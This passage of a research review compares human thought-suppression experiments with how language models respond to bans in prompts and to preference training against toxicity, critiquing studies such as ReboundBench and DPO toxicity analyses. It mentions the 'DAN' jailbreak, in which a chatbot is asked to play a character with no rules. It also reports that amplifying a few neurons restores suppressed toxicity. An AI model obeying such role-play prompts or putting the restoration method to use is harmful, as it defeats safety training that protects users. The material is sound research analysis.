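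Niczyporuk doubts that naming the target makes so much difference. People usually know exactly which thought they want to avoid, both in daily life and in the laboratory, and white-bear experiments show that they can avoid a named thought fairly well when they have spare mental capacity. In the think/no-think task, people also know what they are trying to avoid once a memory intrudes, yet they can still suppress it. People who have more intrusions in one task tend to have more in the other, which suggests that the tasks draw on some of the same abilities.

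The two sets of results may not conflict. After suppressing thoughts of white bears, a student might think of them more often because the light switch and the window have become reminders, yet be slightly worse at producing "bear" in response to a particular cue. There is also no conflict if one of the effects isn't real. The white-bear rebound is doubtful after correction for small-study bias, and Villellas (2026), in *Psychology says suppressing thoughts doesn't have to backfire*, reports a new retest that found strong evidence against the rebound. Suppression-induced forgetting has more support but is also in dispute.

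The best evidence that repeated suppression might backfire is Trinder and Salkovskis's four-day experiment, in which people who suppressed a thought reported more intrusions. They had no cue telling them when to stop the thought and no training in how to stop it, so they may have spent the four days watching for it. The experiment was also small. A better test would have one group practise stopping a thought at a cue for several days, a second watch for it continuously, and a third do neither, and would count how often the thought returned in each group.

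Trained avoidance in a chatbot has more in common with stopping at a cue. A hostile message corresponds to "ordeal" and an insult to "roach", and the chatbot can receive many such messages in training without any instruction that mentions insults. If the human results carried over, a chatbot whose avoidance was removed would produce insults no more often than an untrained copy. They may not, because human inhibition depends on brain systems that a language model lacks.

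Cognitive load still affects people who have practised suppression. According to Niczyporuk, load makes suppression less successful in the think/no-think task too, as do fatigue and lack of sleep. But this may only mean that load weakens avoidance. Evidence of an ironic increase would require people who practise under load to recall the suppressed words better than the baseline words.

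## What happens when a language model is told not to mention something?

White-bear experiments rely on people to report their own thoughts. With a language model, researchers can calculate exactly how probable a forbidden word is at any point in a text, and can look for the concept in the model's activations. Four studies have used these methods to examine instructed avoidance, in which the prompt contains the ban. They found traces of the forbidden concept in nearly every model. But the ban also put the concept into the prompt, and that alone can make a model more likely to return to it.

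### A ban is also a mention

The instruction "do not mention sheep" puts the word "sheep" in the model's context. A page that mentions sheep once is far more likely than an average page to mention them again, and models learn this pattern in pretraining. Almost any sentence about sheep, even one stating that there are none, should therefore make the word more probable for a while. This is a form of priming, and it doesn't require a monitoring process.

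Telling people not to think about a white bear also mentions the bear to them. Some experimenters control for this by telling a comparison group that they can think about anything, including white bears, so that both groups hear about the bear but only one has to avoid thinking about it. The equivalent control for a model is a prompt that mentions sheep in passing without forbidding anything.

The right comparison depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to add "do not mention sheep" to a prompt needs to know what happens without that sentence. If the sentence makes the word "sheep" more probable, it has backfired in practice, whatever the reason. Testing whether a model has anything like Wegner's monitoring process is harder, because it requires a comparison with a prompt that mentions sheep in passing. Both prompts then prime the model, so only the ban differs.

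### Nine models and 5,000 prompts

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann and colleagues tested nine openly available models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to two models with about 20 billion weights. They used a template to build a set of 5,000 prompts, called ReboundBench. Each prompt names a topic, forbids one word and continues with filler text. For example, one prompt contains a request for text about animals on a farm, the instruction "Do not mention sheep" and filler about cows and pigs. Each forbidden word was a common noun that forms a single token, so one probability covers the whole word.

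The filler was up to 1,024 tokens long and came in three kinds. Semantic filler stayed on the topic without using the forbidden word, syntactic filler was grammatical but had little content, and repetition restated the surrounding text. At the end of the filler, the experimenters recorded the probability that the forbidden word would come next, rather than having the models write complete answers.

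They define two measures. The suppression score compares prompts with and without the ban, using the same length of filler, *L*, in both:

*S*(*L*) = average of [log P(word without the ban) − log P(word with the ban)].

A score below zero means the ban makes the word more probable. This is the comparison a developer needs, but it doesn't separate the effect of a ban from the effect of merely mentioning the word, because the prompts without the ban leave out the whole instruction, including the word.

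The published results on filler all use the other measure, which is based on surprisal. A word's surprisal is −log<sub>2</sub> P(word), so it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. The surprisal difference is

Δ*s* = log<sub>2</sub> P(word after this much filler) − average log<sub>2</sub> P(word after the longest filler),

where "longest" means the top 5% of filler lengths. Mann and colleagues assume that the instruction has lost most of its influence by then, which would leave the word at its natural probability. If the difference is positive, they call it ironic rebound.

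### What six bits of "rebound" can mean

Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1/64 just after the instruction and 1/4,096 after long filler. Since 64 is 2<sup>6</sup> and 4,096 is 2<sup>12</sup>, the surprisal difference is −6 − (−12) = 6 bits. The table compares this with invented figures for two other prompts.

| Prompt | P("sheep") straight afterwards | P("sheep") after long filler | Surprisal difference |
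|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions sheep | 1/4,096 | 1/4,096 | 0 bits |
| "The next field is full of sheep" | 1/32 | 1/4,096 | 7 bits |
| "Do not mention sheep" | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 6 bits |

The remark about the next field scores more "rebound" than the ban, even though it forbids nothing. In this example the ban helps a little, because "sheep" is half as probable after the ban as after the remark. The nine real models may have behaved differently, but the surprisal difference can't show whether they did, because it compares two prompts that both contain a ban.

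Priming and ordinary context could also explain why scores were highest with semantic filler and lowest with repetition. After a passage about cows and pigs, "sheep" is a natural next word whether or not the model was told to avoid it.

The differences between models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. GPT-NeoX-20B and Bloom-560M had the highest average scores, and both are pretrained models with no training in following instructions, so it is hard to see how they could have been trying to avoid a word. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has such training, averaged nearly 5 bits less than Bloom-560M. But Pythia-410M, which has no such training, also averaged nearly 5 bits less, so training in following instructions can't be the whole explanation.

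Mann and colleagues also report that the effect lasted longer in models that distinguished more sharply between neutral and negative statements about a concept (*r* = .44). They suggest that models with richer representations may find it harder to suppress a concept. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about −.3 to .85, so the result could easily be due to chance.

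### Longer filler weakens the effect

Wegner's theory predicts that load makes suppression fail, so a forbidden word should become more probable as load increases. Mann and colleagues treat filler as load and state in their abstract that rebound intensifies with longer filler, but the results in their appendix show the opposite. On a scale from 0 for the shortest filler to 1 for the longest, the effect falls to half its peak between 0.04 and 0.23 in eight of the nine models. The effect is therefore strongest near the instruction and fades quickly as the filler gets longer, as one would expect of priming.

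The choice of baseline also makes the theory's prediction almost impossible to confirm. A model that behaved just as the theory predicts might give "sheep" a probability of 1/4,096 straight after the ban and 1/256 after long filler. Its surprisal difference straight after the ban would be −12 − (−8) = −4 bits, which Mann and colleagues would classify as suppression.

The ninth model, GPT-OSS-20B, came closest to this pattern. It showed little rebound or a negative score, averaging 10.7 bits lower than Bloom. Mann and colleagues suggest that its architecture or a larger share of synthetic text in its training might be responsible. Perhaps it followed the instruction, but less reliably as the text moved further from it. That would be weakened avoidance, unless the word eventually became more probable than it would have been without the ban.

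Filler text is probably a poor substitute for cognitive load. A thousand tokens of filler mainly separate the instruction from the point of measurement, which is more like adding a delay than adding a second task.

### Components that raise and lower the forbidden word

To see how the effect arises, Mann and colleagues disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. This model has more than 1,000 heads, spread over 32 successive layers. If the score *s* of the forbidden word fell when they disabled a head, that head had been making the word more probable.

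About 27% of the attention heads raised the forbidden word's score, 30% lowered it and 44% made almost no difference. Typically, 15 to 20 heads produced most of the effect. The heads that lowered the score most were in layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. The earliest layers mostly lowered it. The largest effects changed the score by about 4 points. Because a word's probability depends on exp(*s*), where *s* is its score, an increase of 4 multiplies its odds by about 55.

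A model needs both heads that suppress words and heads that amplify them for ordinary writing, in which some words should recur and others shouldn't. Finding both kinds therefore does not by itself show that the model has counterparts to Wegner's operating and monitoring processes. Mann and colleagues cite earlier research that found a head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to copy words. One way to check whether the heads are responding to the ban is to disable them while the model processes a passing mention of sheep. If the amplifying heads raise the word's score just as much there, their effect isn't specific to the ban.

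### Five ways to ask about the Arctic

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested more directly whether a ban works by having models write answers. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, and 136 requests whose answers might mention one of them. Each request had five versions. The table shows the five versions of "Describe an arctic environment", with average results across all the concepts for their main model, Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity score measures how close an answer's meaning is to the concept.

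| Added to the request | Answers that named the concept | Similarity to the concept | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| "Include white bear in the description" | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| "Do not mention white bear" | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| A ban on mentioning or alluding to a large white Arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
| "Do not mention flowers" | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

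None of the reported answers under the direct ban named the concept, compared with 10% of answers to the bare request. However, Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that named a forbidden concept from their analyses of suppression, and 33 answers are missing from the row for the direct ban. If all 33 were excluded for this reason, the true rate was about 8%, and the ban made little difference. Either way, there is no sign that the ban led the model to name the concept more often.

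The ban may also have moved the meaning of the answers slightly toward the forbidden concept. Across matched prompts, answers written under the ban were closer to the concept than answers to the bare request by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021, *d* = 0.23). When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this shift as evidence that the forbidden concept still influences what the model writes.

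The drift is about a tenth as large as the effect of asking for the concept, and it reverses when the control is a ban on something unrelated. Answers under "Do not mention white bear" were less similar to white bears than answers under "Do not mention flowers" (*d* = −0.26). This suggests that adding any ban to the request causes the drift, perhaps by changing the length or style of the answer, and that banning the concept itself reduces it. However, the comparison excluded answers that named the concept, which probably lowered the average similarity when the concept was banned and may make that ban look more effective than it was.

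### Reading the forbidden concept from activations

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained probes to detect each concept, using sentences that did or didn't involve it. The probes classified about 80% of new examples correctly. They then applied the probes to the model's activations under each version of the request. The table gives average readings for the tokens associated with the concept, such as the words "white bear".

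| Layer | Concept absent from the prompt | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The forbidden concept clearly remained readable. From layer 8 onwards, readings were highest when the prompt requested the concept, slightly lower when the prompt forbade it and much lower when the prompt never mentioned it. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe this only as persistence of the concept, because their standard for a true white-bear effect requires higher readings when the concept is forbidden than when it is requested.

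The row for layer 0 measures each token's representation before the model has done any processing. The representation can't yet reflect whether the prompt forbids or requests a bear, so the two readings are identical. The gap between a forbidden concept and an absent one is already 0.58 at this layer, and it is 0.59 at the last. The presence of the words in the prompt could account for a gap of this size without any effect of the ban.

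In a few early layers, the reading was higher for a forbidden concept than for a requested one. The largest such difference appeared when the experimenters used only the activations at the last token. At layer 3, the average was 0.67 for a forbidden concept, 0.37 for a requested one and 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention it. Word position offers a simpler explanation than a true white-bear effect, because "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept and "Include white bear in the description" does not. Swapping the word order would be an easy way to test this explanation.

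Ramnauth and Scassellati included a ban that describes the concept without naming it, because they anticipated the objection about wording. They tested this indirect ban on three models and averaged the probe's readings over all tokens and layers.

| Model | Concept absent | Concept described and forbidden | Concept requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
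| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The result rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the probe merely detects the words "white bear", but it doesn't rule out priming by meaning. A model that understands a description of a large white mammal living in the Arctic has to represent a polar bear, whatever the prompt then asks it to do. The experiment lacks a control prompt that describes the animal without telling the model to avoid it.

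The experimenters also found that, contrary to their expectations, attention heads on average focused slightly less on the concept's tokens when the prompt forbade the concept than when it requested it. A few heads in the middle layers focused more on them when the concept was forbidden. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that a model may have to keep the concept available to check its output against it.

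### Copying a sentence without thinking of aquariums

The studies so far told models not to use a word, whereas the white-bear instruction tells people not to think about something. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) came closer to that instruction by asking models to copy an unrelated sentence, such as one about an old clock, and adding "Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence". In another condition, the prompt told the model to think about aquariums. The models wrote the same sentence in both conditions, so any difference had to be in their activations.

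To measure how strongly a model represented aquariums, Lindsey recorded its activations just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums". He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, which left a pattern specific to aquariums. He compared this pattern with the model's activations while it copied text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. As a baseline, he used patterns for other unrelated words. He did this for 50 words in nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.1.

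All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most still represented it above baseline in the second case. The difference usually emerged in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. It tended to be larger in older, less capable models, so more capable models were no better at suppressing the word.

Models also differed in their last layers, which determine the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the concept's representation stayed above baseline to the end, as though the model had some tendency to write the word. In more recent models such as Opus 4.1, it fell back to baseline by the final layer. Lindsey suggests that these models may be so confident about the next word of the sentence that its signal outweighs everything else. If so, a concept can be active in the middle layers with practically no effect on what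 the model writes, and a strong representation there is poor evidence that the model is about to write a forbidden word.

The baseline has the same weakness as the other studies' comparisons, because the prompt contains "aquariums" but not the baseline words. Lindsey is not surprised that the concept persists, since some attention heads probably carry information forward from earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately. He is more interested in why the instruction changes the concept's strength, and proposes that the model marks some material as worth attending to. Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as instructing it to think about them.

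Lindsey also tried prompts that mention aquariums without any instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negative. Opus 4.1 showed little or no difference between the positive and negative versions. It was therefore responding to an instruction or incentive, not just to the word "don't". However, he did not use these prompts to compare a ban with a mention.

### Forbidden, irrelevant or merely mentioned

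Anthropic made that comparison in a July 2026 follow-up, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using the newer Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The experiments used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Ranking the words by how strongly their patterns are present at each point gives a readable list of what the model is disposed to output.

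As in Lindsey's experiment, the models copied a sentence while the prompt also mentioned an unrelated concept. The researchers recorded how often the concept reached the top of the list at any point during copying. They tried five to eight wordings of each type of prompt.

| What the prompt did | How often the concept reached the top of the list |
|---|---|
| Said nothing about the concept | Almost never |
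| Named it, with no instruction | On most trials |
| Told the model to concentrate on it | Slightly more often than with a mention |
| Told the model not to think about it | About as often as with a mention |
| Called it irrelevant to the task | Well below the rate with a mention |

This pattern held when the concept was a member of a category, such as a citrus fruit, and when it was a sum to work out. A third task, counting the characters in a line, gave less consistent results.

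Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that forbidden concepts appeared much more than concepts the prompt never mentioned, and compares this with people's difficulty in not thinking about white bears. The reported difference is accurate, but mentioning a concept without forbidding it had the same effect. The ban therefore failed to reduce the priming, but it didn't measurably increase it either, as an ironic rebound would.

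The measure records only whether a concept reached the top somewhere, so it could miss a ban that made the concept more intense or longer lasting. It can detect a reduction, however, as it did with the "irrelevant" wording. That wording may also be a practical alternative to a ban, but the experiment measured only activations, and calling sheep irrelevant may not keep them out of an answer about farm animals.

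### Does the model notice its own failure?

In a further experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The concept was among the top five words at some point in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also made the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the pretrained version of the same model. Neither ever appeared when the prompt told the model to think about the concept.

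The researchers tentatively interpret this as a monitoring process detecting a forbidden thought, but they have not shown that the failure causes these words to appear. An instruction not to think about something might produce "fail" and "damn" simply because people who write about such instructions usually write about failing. The best test would compare trials in which the model avoided the concept with trials in which it didn't, but the model almost never avoided it.

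In Wegner's theory, monitoring makes the target more likely to come to mind, so finding a genuine monitor in a model would not be enough to show that the theory applies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports another relevant experiment. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 descriptions that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked it to name either the country described or a different one. In some trials, they removed the pattern for "France" from the model's activations as it answered.

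Removing the pattern from later layers made the model less likely to answer "France" to either question. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it give that answer about five times as often when it had to avoid it. Removing the pattern for a different country had a much smaller effect. These results come from 63 items that the model normally answered correctly both ways.

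This is the best evidence so far that a model uses its representation of a concept to avoid that concept. It supports the first half of the claim in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that a model keeps a representation of a forbidden answer and checks its output against it. It also counts against an ironic effect in this task, because removing the early representation should have reduced the number of slips if that representation were causing them.

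### Which outcome does each study show?

Removal is impossible in all of these experiments because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The tendency to write about sheep is still there after someone deletes the instruction. The remaining possible outcomes are stable avoidance, weakened avoidance and ironic increase.

The results of Mann and colleagues don't show which of these occurred. In eight models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the ban than after long filler. An ironic increase could explain this, but so could a ban that only partly counteracts strong priming, equally well. The low scores of GPT-OSS-20B suggest weakened avoidance, in which the instruction works at first and then loses some of its effect.

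The answers that Ramnauth and Scassellati collected best fit stable avoidance, unless their exclusions produced the rate of zero. They never made avoidance difficult for the model, so it might have failed on a harder task. The activations show that the concept persisted, but they don't show whether the model was more likely to write about it.

Lindsey measured only representations, and his baseline can't distinguish weakened avoidance from an ironic increase. The follow-up on newer models, which can distinguish them, found that models told not to think about a concept represented it roughly as strongly as when it was simply mentioned. The instruction had almost no effect inside the models, which is the most extreme form of weakened avoidance. The sentence they copied contained no trace of the concept.

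All of this evidence was collected while the ban was in force, so it is about immediate enhancement, not rebound. To test for rebound, researchers could lift the ban partway through a conversation, tell the model that it can now write about anything, and count how often it mentions sheep. They would compare the result with an otherwise identical conversation in which sheep were mentioned just as often but never forbidden.

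## What changes in a model that is trained to avoid something?

If a prompt tells a model to avoid something, a developer can end the avoidance by deleting that instruction. Training a model to avoid something changes its weights, and whether the result resembles suppression depends on what those changes do. For example, training might destroy a chatbot's ability to write insults, leave the ability intact but unused, or do something in between.

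### A training update in numbers

Suppose a chatbot has a 50% chance of answering a hostile message with a calm reply, a 30% chance of a curt one and a 20% chance of an insult. A developer marks the calm reply as better than the insult and trains the chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This common method trains a model on pairs of answers without using a second model to predict people's preferences.

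DPO measures how far training has widened the gap between the two answers:

*m* = log[P(calm) / P(insult)] now − log[P(calm) / P(insult)] before training.

It then changes the model so as to reduce the loss

−log[1 / (1 + exp(−β*m*))],

which shrinks as *m* grows. The constant β controls how closely the model has to stay to its original behaviour. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each reply as a single token, set β to 1 and let each update act directly on the scores with a step size of 1. Each update then raises the calm reply's score by 1/(1 + exp(*m*)) and lowers the insult's score by the same amount.

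| | Calm | Curt | Insult | Size of the next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.50 |
| After one update | 66.2% | 24.1% | 9.7% | 0.27 |
| After two | 73.3% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 0.18 |
| After three | 77.3% | 18.0% | 4.7% | 0.13 |

The curt reply becomes less probable although nobody has penalised it. The updates get smaller as the gap widens, and the insult's probability never reaches zero. After three updates, the insult's score has fallen by less than 1 point.

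In a real model, an update changes the weights that produce the scores. It could lower the insult's score by damaging the model's ability to compose insults, by weakening the link between hostile messages and that ability, or by strengthening something that works against it. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers, so it doesn't favour erasing the ability over leaving it unused. If anything, a requirement to stay close to the original model favours small changes.

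Because the loss depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this excessive suppression of both answers as a problem with standard DPO and proposes a way to limit it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) addresses a related problem called squeezing, in which making a rejected answer less likely shifts probability to outputs the developer didn't intend. It weakens the push against the rejected answer separately for each pair, depending on the model's current probabilities. In both cases, the rejected answer still becomes less likely, and the side effects are on other answers.

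Once training ends, the chatbot's weights are fixed, and it does the same kind of calculation for each token of a polite reply as for each token of a recipe. A person trying not to think of a white bear, by contrast, has to remember the aim and keep finding distractions, and the effort lapses when something else demands attention. Training might produce weights that check for insults as the model writes, since such a check could help to avoid them, but it can also make insults less likely without one.

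### What training left in place in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to see what preference training does inside a model. They used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, to write less toxic text, with fewer insults, slurs and obscenities.

Lee and colleagues began by looking for the parts of the model that produce toxic words. Each layer of GPT-2 Medium contains 4,096 neurons. A neuron responds when the model's activations match a certain input pattern, and adds its own output pattern to them, scaled by the strength of the response. They trained a probe that told toxic comments from ordinary ones with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 neurons whose output patterns most resembled the probe's weights. Several of these patterns corresponded to recognisable groups of words, such as swearwords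 or terms of contempt. Subtracting one of them from the model's final activations cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained the model on pairs of continuations for the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one came from a version of GPT-2 steered towards toxicity. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts had fallen to 0.208. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with a swearword and the trained one with "work", although the swearword was still the trained model's third most likely continuation.

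Training had barely changed the weights, and when Lee and colleagues compared each part of the model before and after, the cosine similarity was always above 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. The toxic neurons kept their output patterns but responded less, because many slight changes in earlier layers had combined to shift the activations away from the input patterns that trigger these neurons. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removed it.

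To check this, the researchers made seven of the toxic neurons ten times as sensitive to their inputs. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost exactly its level before training, and the quality of the text hardly changed. In the terms of the polite chatbot example, this is the extreme case of weakened avoidance, because the behaviour returned to its original level but did not meaningfully exceed it.

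However, Lee and colleagues compared the altered model with an unaltered GPT-2. The equivalent of copy B would be a GPT-2 without the training to avoid toxicity but with the same seven neurons made more sensitive, and its score might have been much higher than 0.458. If so, the training was still reducing toxicity after the alteration. The experiment shows that the toxic neurons still worked, but it can't rule out other changes.

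### A correction: small shifts everywhere

Lee later helped to correct part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which tested how much of the improvement came from the toxic neurons responding less. The researchers took a model that had not yet been trained with DPO, set the responses of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. If the neurons' weaker responses were the main reason for the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it.

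| Model | Toxicity before training | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

It reproduced at most a quarter of the effect, and very little in two of the models. The rest came from small shifts in how neurons throughout the model responded. Neurons whose outputs pointed towards toxicity tended to respond less, and neurons whose outputs pointed away from it tended to respond more. Only 52% to 58% of neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity. The others changed in a way that increased it, so the improvement was the net effect.

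Yang and colleagues copied over DPO's changes to all the neurons that reduced toxicity. This matched or beat DPO itself in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close in the other two models. It left out the neurons whose changes had increased toxicity, which probably explains why it sometimes did better than DPO.

Part of the earlier finding still holds after the correction. In all four models, the neurons' output patterns were nearly identical before and after training, so training had not removed the components that promote toxic words. But the correction weakens the argument from the similarity of the weights. If thousands of tiny changes can more than halve a model's toxicity, tiny changes might also damage an ability while leaving a cosine similarity of 0.99. Better evidence that an ability survives is that it comes back easily, which the next section examines.

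If training suppressed toxic behaviour in these four models, it did so without the single brake suggested by the idea of bypassing a few toxic neurons. Such a brake could fail and let the old behaviour out all at once. Yang and colleagues could largely reproduce the effect of training without supposing that anything in the model searches for toxicity. Both studies had models with 8 billion weights or fewer continue short, provocative prompts, so a large chatbot with much more varied training might work differently.

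### Does avoiding insults require representing them?

Some people expect that training a model to avoid something will backfire. To avoid insults reliably, for example, a model has to distinguish them from other remarks, so it needs some representation of insults. Training that relies on this representation keeps it in use, so on this view insults should end up easier to elicit than if the model had never been trained to avoid them.

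The best-known version of this argument is the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo (2023) proposed it in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, on the forum LessWrong, to explain chatbots that suddenly turned hostile. The claim, as restated in *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, is that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it.

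Part of Nardo's argument is that a precise description of a polite assistant is also very nearly a description of a rude one, because the two characters are mostly opposites. A model that has learned the polite character therefore needs little extra prompting to produce the rude one. Nardo also argues that a long conversation might tip a model from the polite character into the rude one, but hardly ever back, because a rude character can pretend to be polite, while an open insult fits only a rude one. LessWrong's summary page, *Waluigi Effect*, adds that models learn from the internet's many stories in which a seemingly good character turns out to have been evil.

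The summary page gives jailbreaks as real examples. These are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its training, such as "DAN", in which the user asks it to play a character with no rules. Jailbreaks show that the unwanted behaviour is still available, but showing that training made it easier to bring out would require the same test on a copy without that training. A pretrained model will often continue an insulting conversation without a jailbreak, so by this comparison training has usually made insults harder to obtain.

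Some people who take the Waluigi effect seriously also doubt that it always occurs. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* suggests that it won't occur for simple properties if the training text already contains both the property and its opposite. That would exclude politeness, because any large collection of internet text contains plenty of both courtesy and abuse. Training a model to be polite would teach it very little about rudeness that it didn't already know.

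*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to describe the effect mathematically. It treats a model's output as a combination of several personas and examines how they change when the combined output is constrained. A simplified case shows how a constraint could produce an opposite persona. Suppose a model's replies come equally often from two personas, each hostile 10% of the time. If one persona's rate falls to 2% but the overall rate has to stay at 10%, the other's must rise to 18%.

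Post-training, however, is meant to change the overall rate. If that rate can fall, one persona can improve without another getting worse. The mathematics describes one way a Waluigi could arise, but measurements are needed to establish that training produces one.

The weakest step in the general argument is the inference that a model that represents something is more likely to do it. A representation affects a word's score through the weights that connect them, and those weights can be negative. Suppose a model represents "this is a chance to insult someone" with a strength of 2, and each unit adds 0.5 to the score of an insult, for a total of +1. Training might raise the strength to 3 but change the connection to −1 per unit, for a total of −3. The model would then represent the opportunity more strongly, but the odds of an insult would fall to about 1/55 of what they were. In Anthropic's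 experiment, removing the concept of France from Sonnet 4.5 made the model name the forbidden country more often, so the representation had been helping the model avoid naming it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran a similar test on a larger scale. They pretrained a series of models with 1 billion weights on the same clean web text, adding enough posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the training text. Models trained on more of these posts represented toxicity more distinctly. Probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate on average for the 25% model than for the model trained only on clean text, and some of the 25% model's attention heads were especially good at detecting toxic text. Of the 50 words closest to the best probe's pattern, about 11 were toxic, compared with about 6 for the clean-text model.

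Without intervention, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose. Li and colleagues then tried to make them less toxic, either by instructing them to be respectful or by steering, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. With this treatment, models that had seen some abusive text were less toxic than the model that had seen none, but the benefit reversed when the share of abusive text became too large. The clearer representation of toxicity in the models that had seen some abusive text allowed more precise steering.

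So a model can represent toxicity more clearly and still produce less of it, if steering or an instruction acts on that representation. Neither is trained avoidance, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when they stop. Without them, the models that represented toxicity most clearly also produced the most of it, because they had learned to recognise it and to write it from the same posts.

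### Forbidding one answer or teaching another

In the 1987 experiments, students who were told to think about a red Volkswagen as a distraction rebounded less than students who had to find their own distractions. Similarly, developers can either penalise an unwanted answer or teach the model what to do instead.

Suppose the invented chatbot's developer penalises the insult, lowering its score by 1, without favouring any alternative. The insult's probability falls from 20% to 8.4%, while the calm reply rises from 50% to 57.2% and the curt one from 30% to 34.3%. The penalty leaves the other replies in the same proportion to each other, so the model replaces insults with whatever it was already likely to say. The first DPO update cut insults by a similar amount but also reduced curt replies, because it explicitly favoured calm ones.

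*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how such unplanned changes happen. It applies the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how a trait spreads when it is associated with reproductive success. In training, high-scoring answers take the place of successful parents. The first experiment used a toy model, a table of possible answers whose probabilities changed through reinforcement learning. Traits associated with high rewards became more common even when not rewarded directly, and those associated with low rewards became rarer. Training could not change a trait that no answer displayed.

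This counts against the simplest form of the Waluigi effect, because a penalised behaviour is associated with low rewards and should therefore decline. It also means that penalties can only act on behaviour that appears during training, and not on tendencies that emerge only in unfamiliar situations. However, a table treats each answer separately, while a language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so training on some answers can affect others that never came up.

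*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a chatbot to avoid one subject and discuss another when told to. The subject to avoid is the "pink elephant", named after the saying about not thinking of an elephant, and the replacement is the "grey elephant". For example, a university's chatbot might have to talk about its own courses and not mention a rival's. Prompts alone did not achieve this reliably at the time.

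The researchers generated artificial conversations in which an answer mentioned the forbidden subject, then had a model criticise and rewrite that answer. They trained with DPO, using the rewritten answer as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. After training, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model avoided the forbidden subject significantly better than the standard chat version or a prompting baseline. On their test, it did as well as GPT-4, then one of the most capable models.

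Training therefore made avoidance more reliable, with no sign that it made the subject harder to avoid. But the experiment combined instructed and trained avoidance, because the prompt still named the pink elephant and training taught the model to follow such prompts. It also combined penalty and replacement, because every training pair contained a bad answer to make less likely and a good one to imitate. Castricato and colleagues can't tell from this whether the grey elephant helped in the way the Volkswagen seems to have.

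The more recent *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* concludes that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, is a stage where developers can strongly influence how safely Google's Gemini behaves. This fits the idea that giving a model a replacement behaviour matters, although the paper doesn't directly compare imitating good answers with penalising bad ones.

### A penalty that made a model quieter

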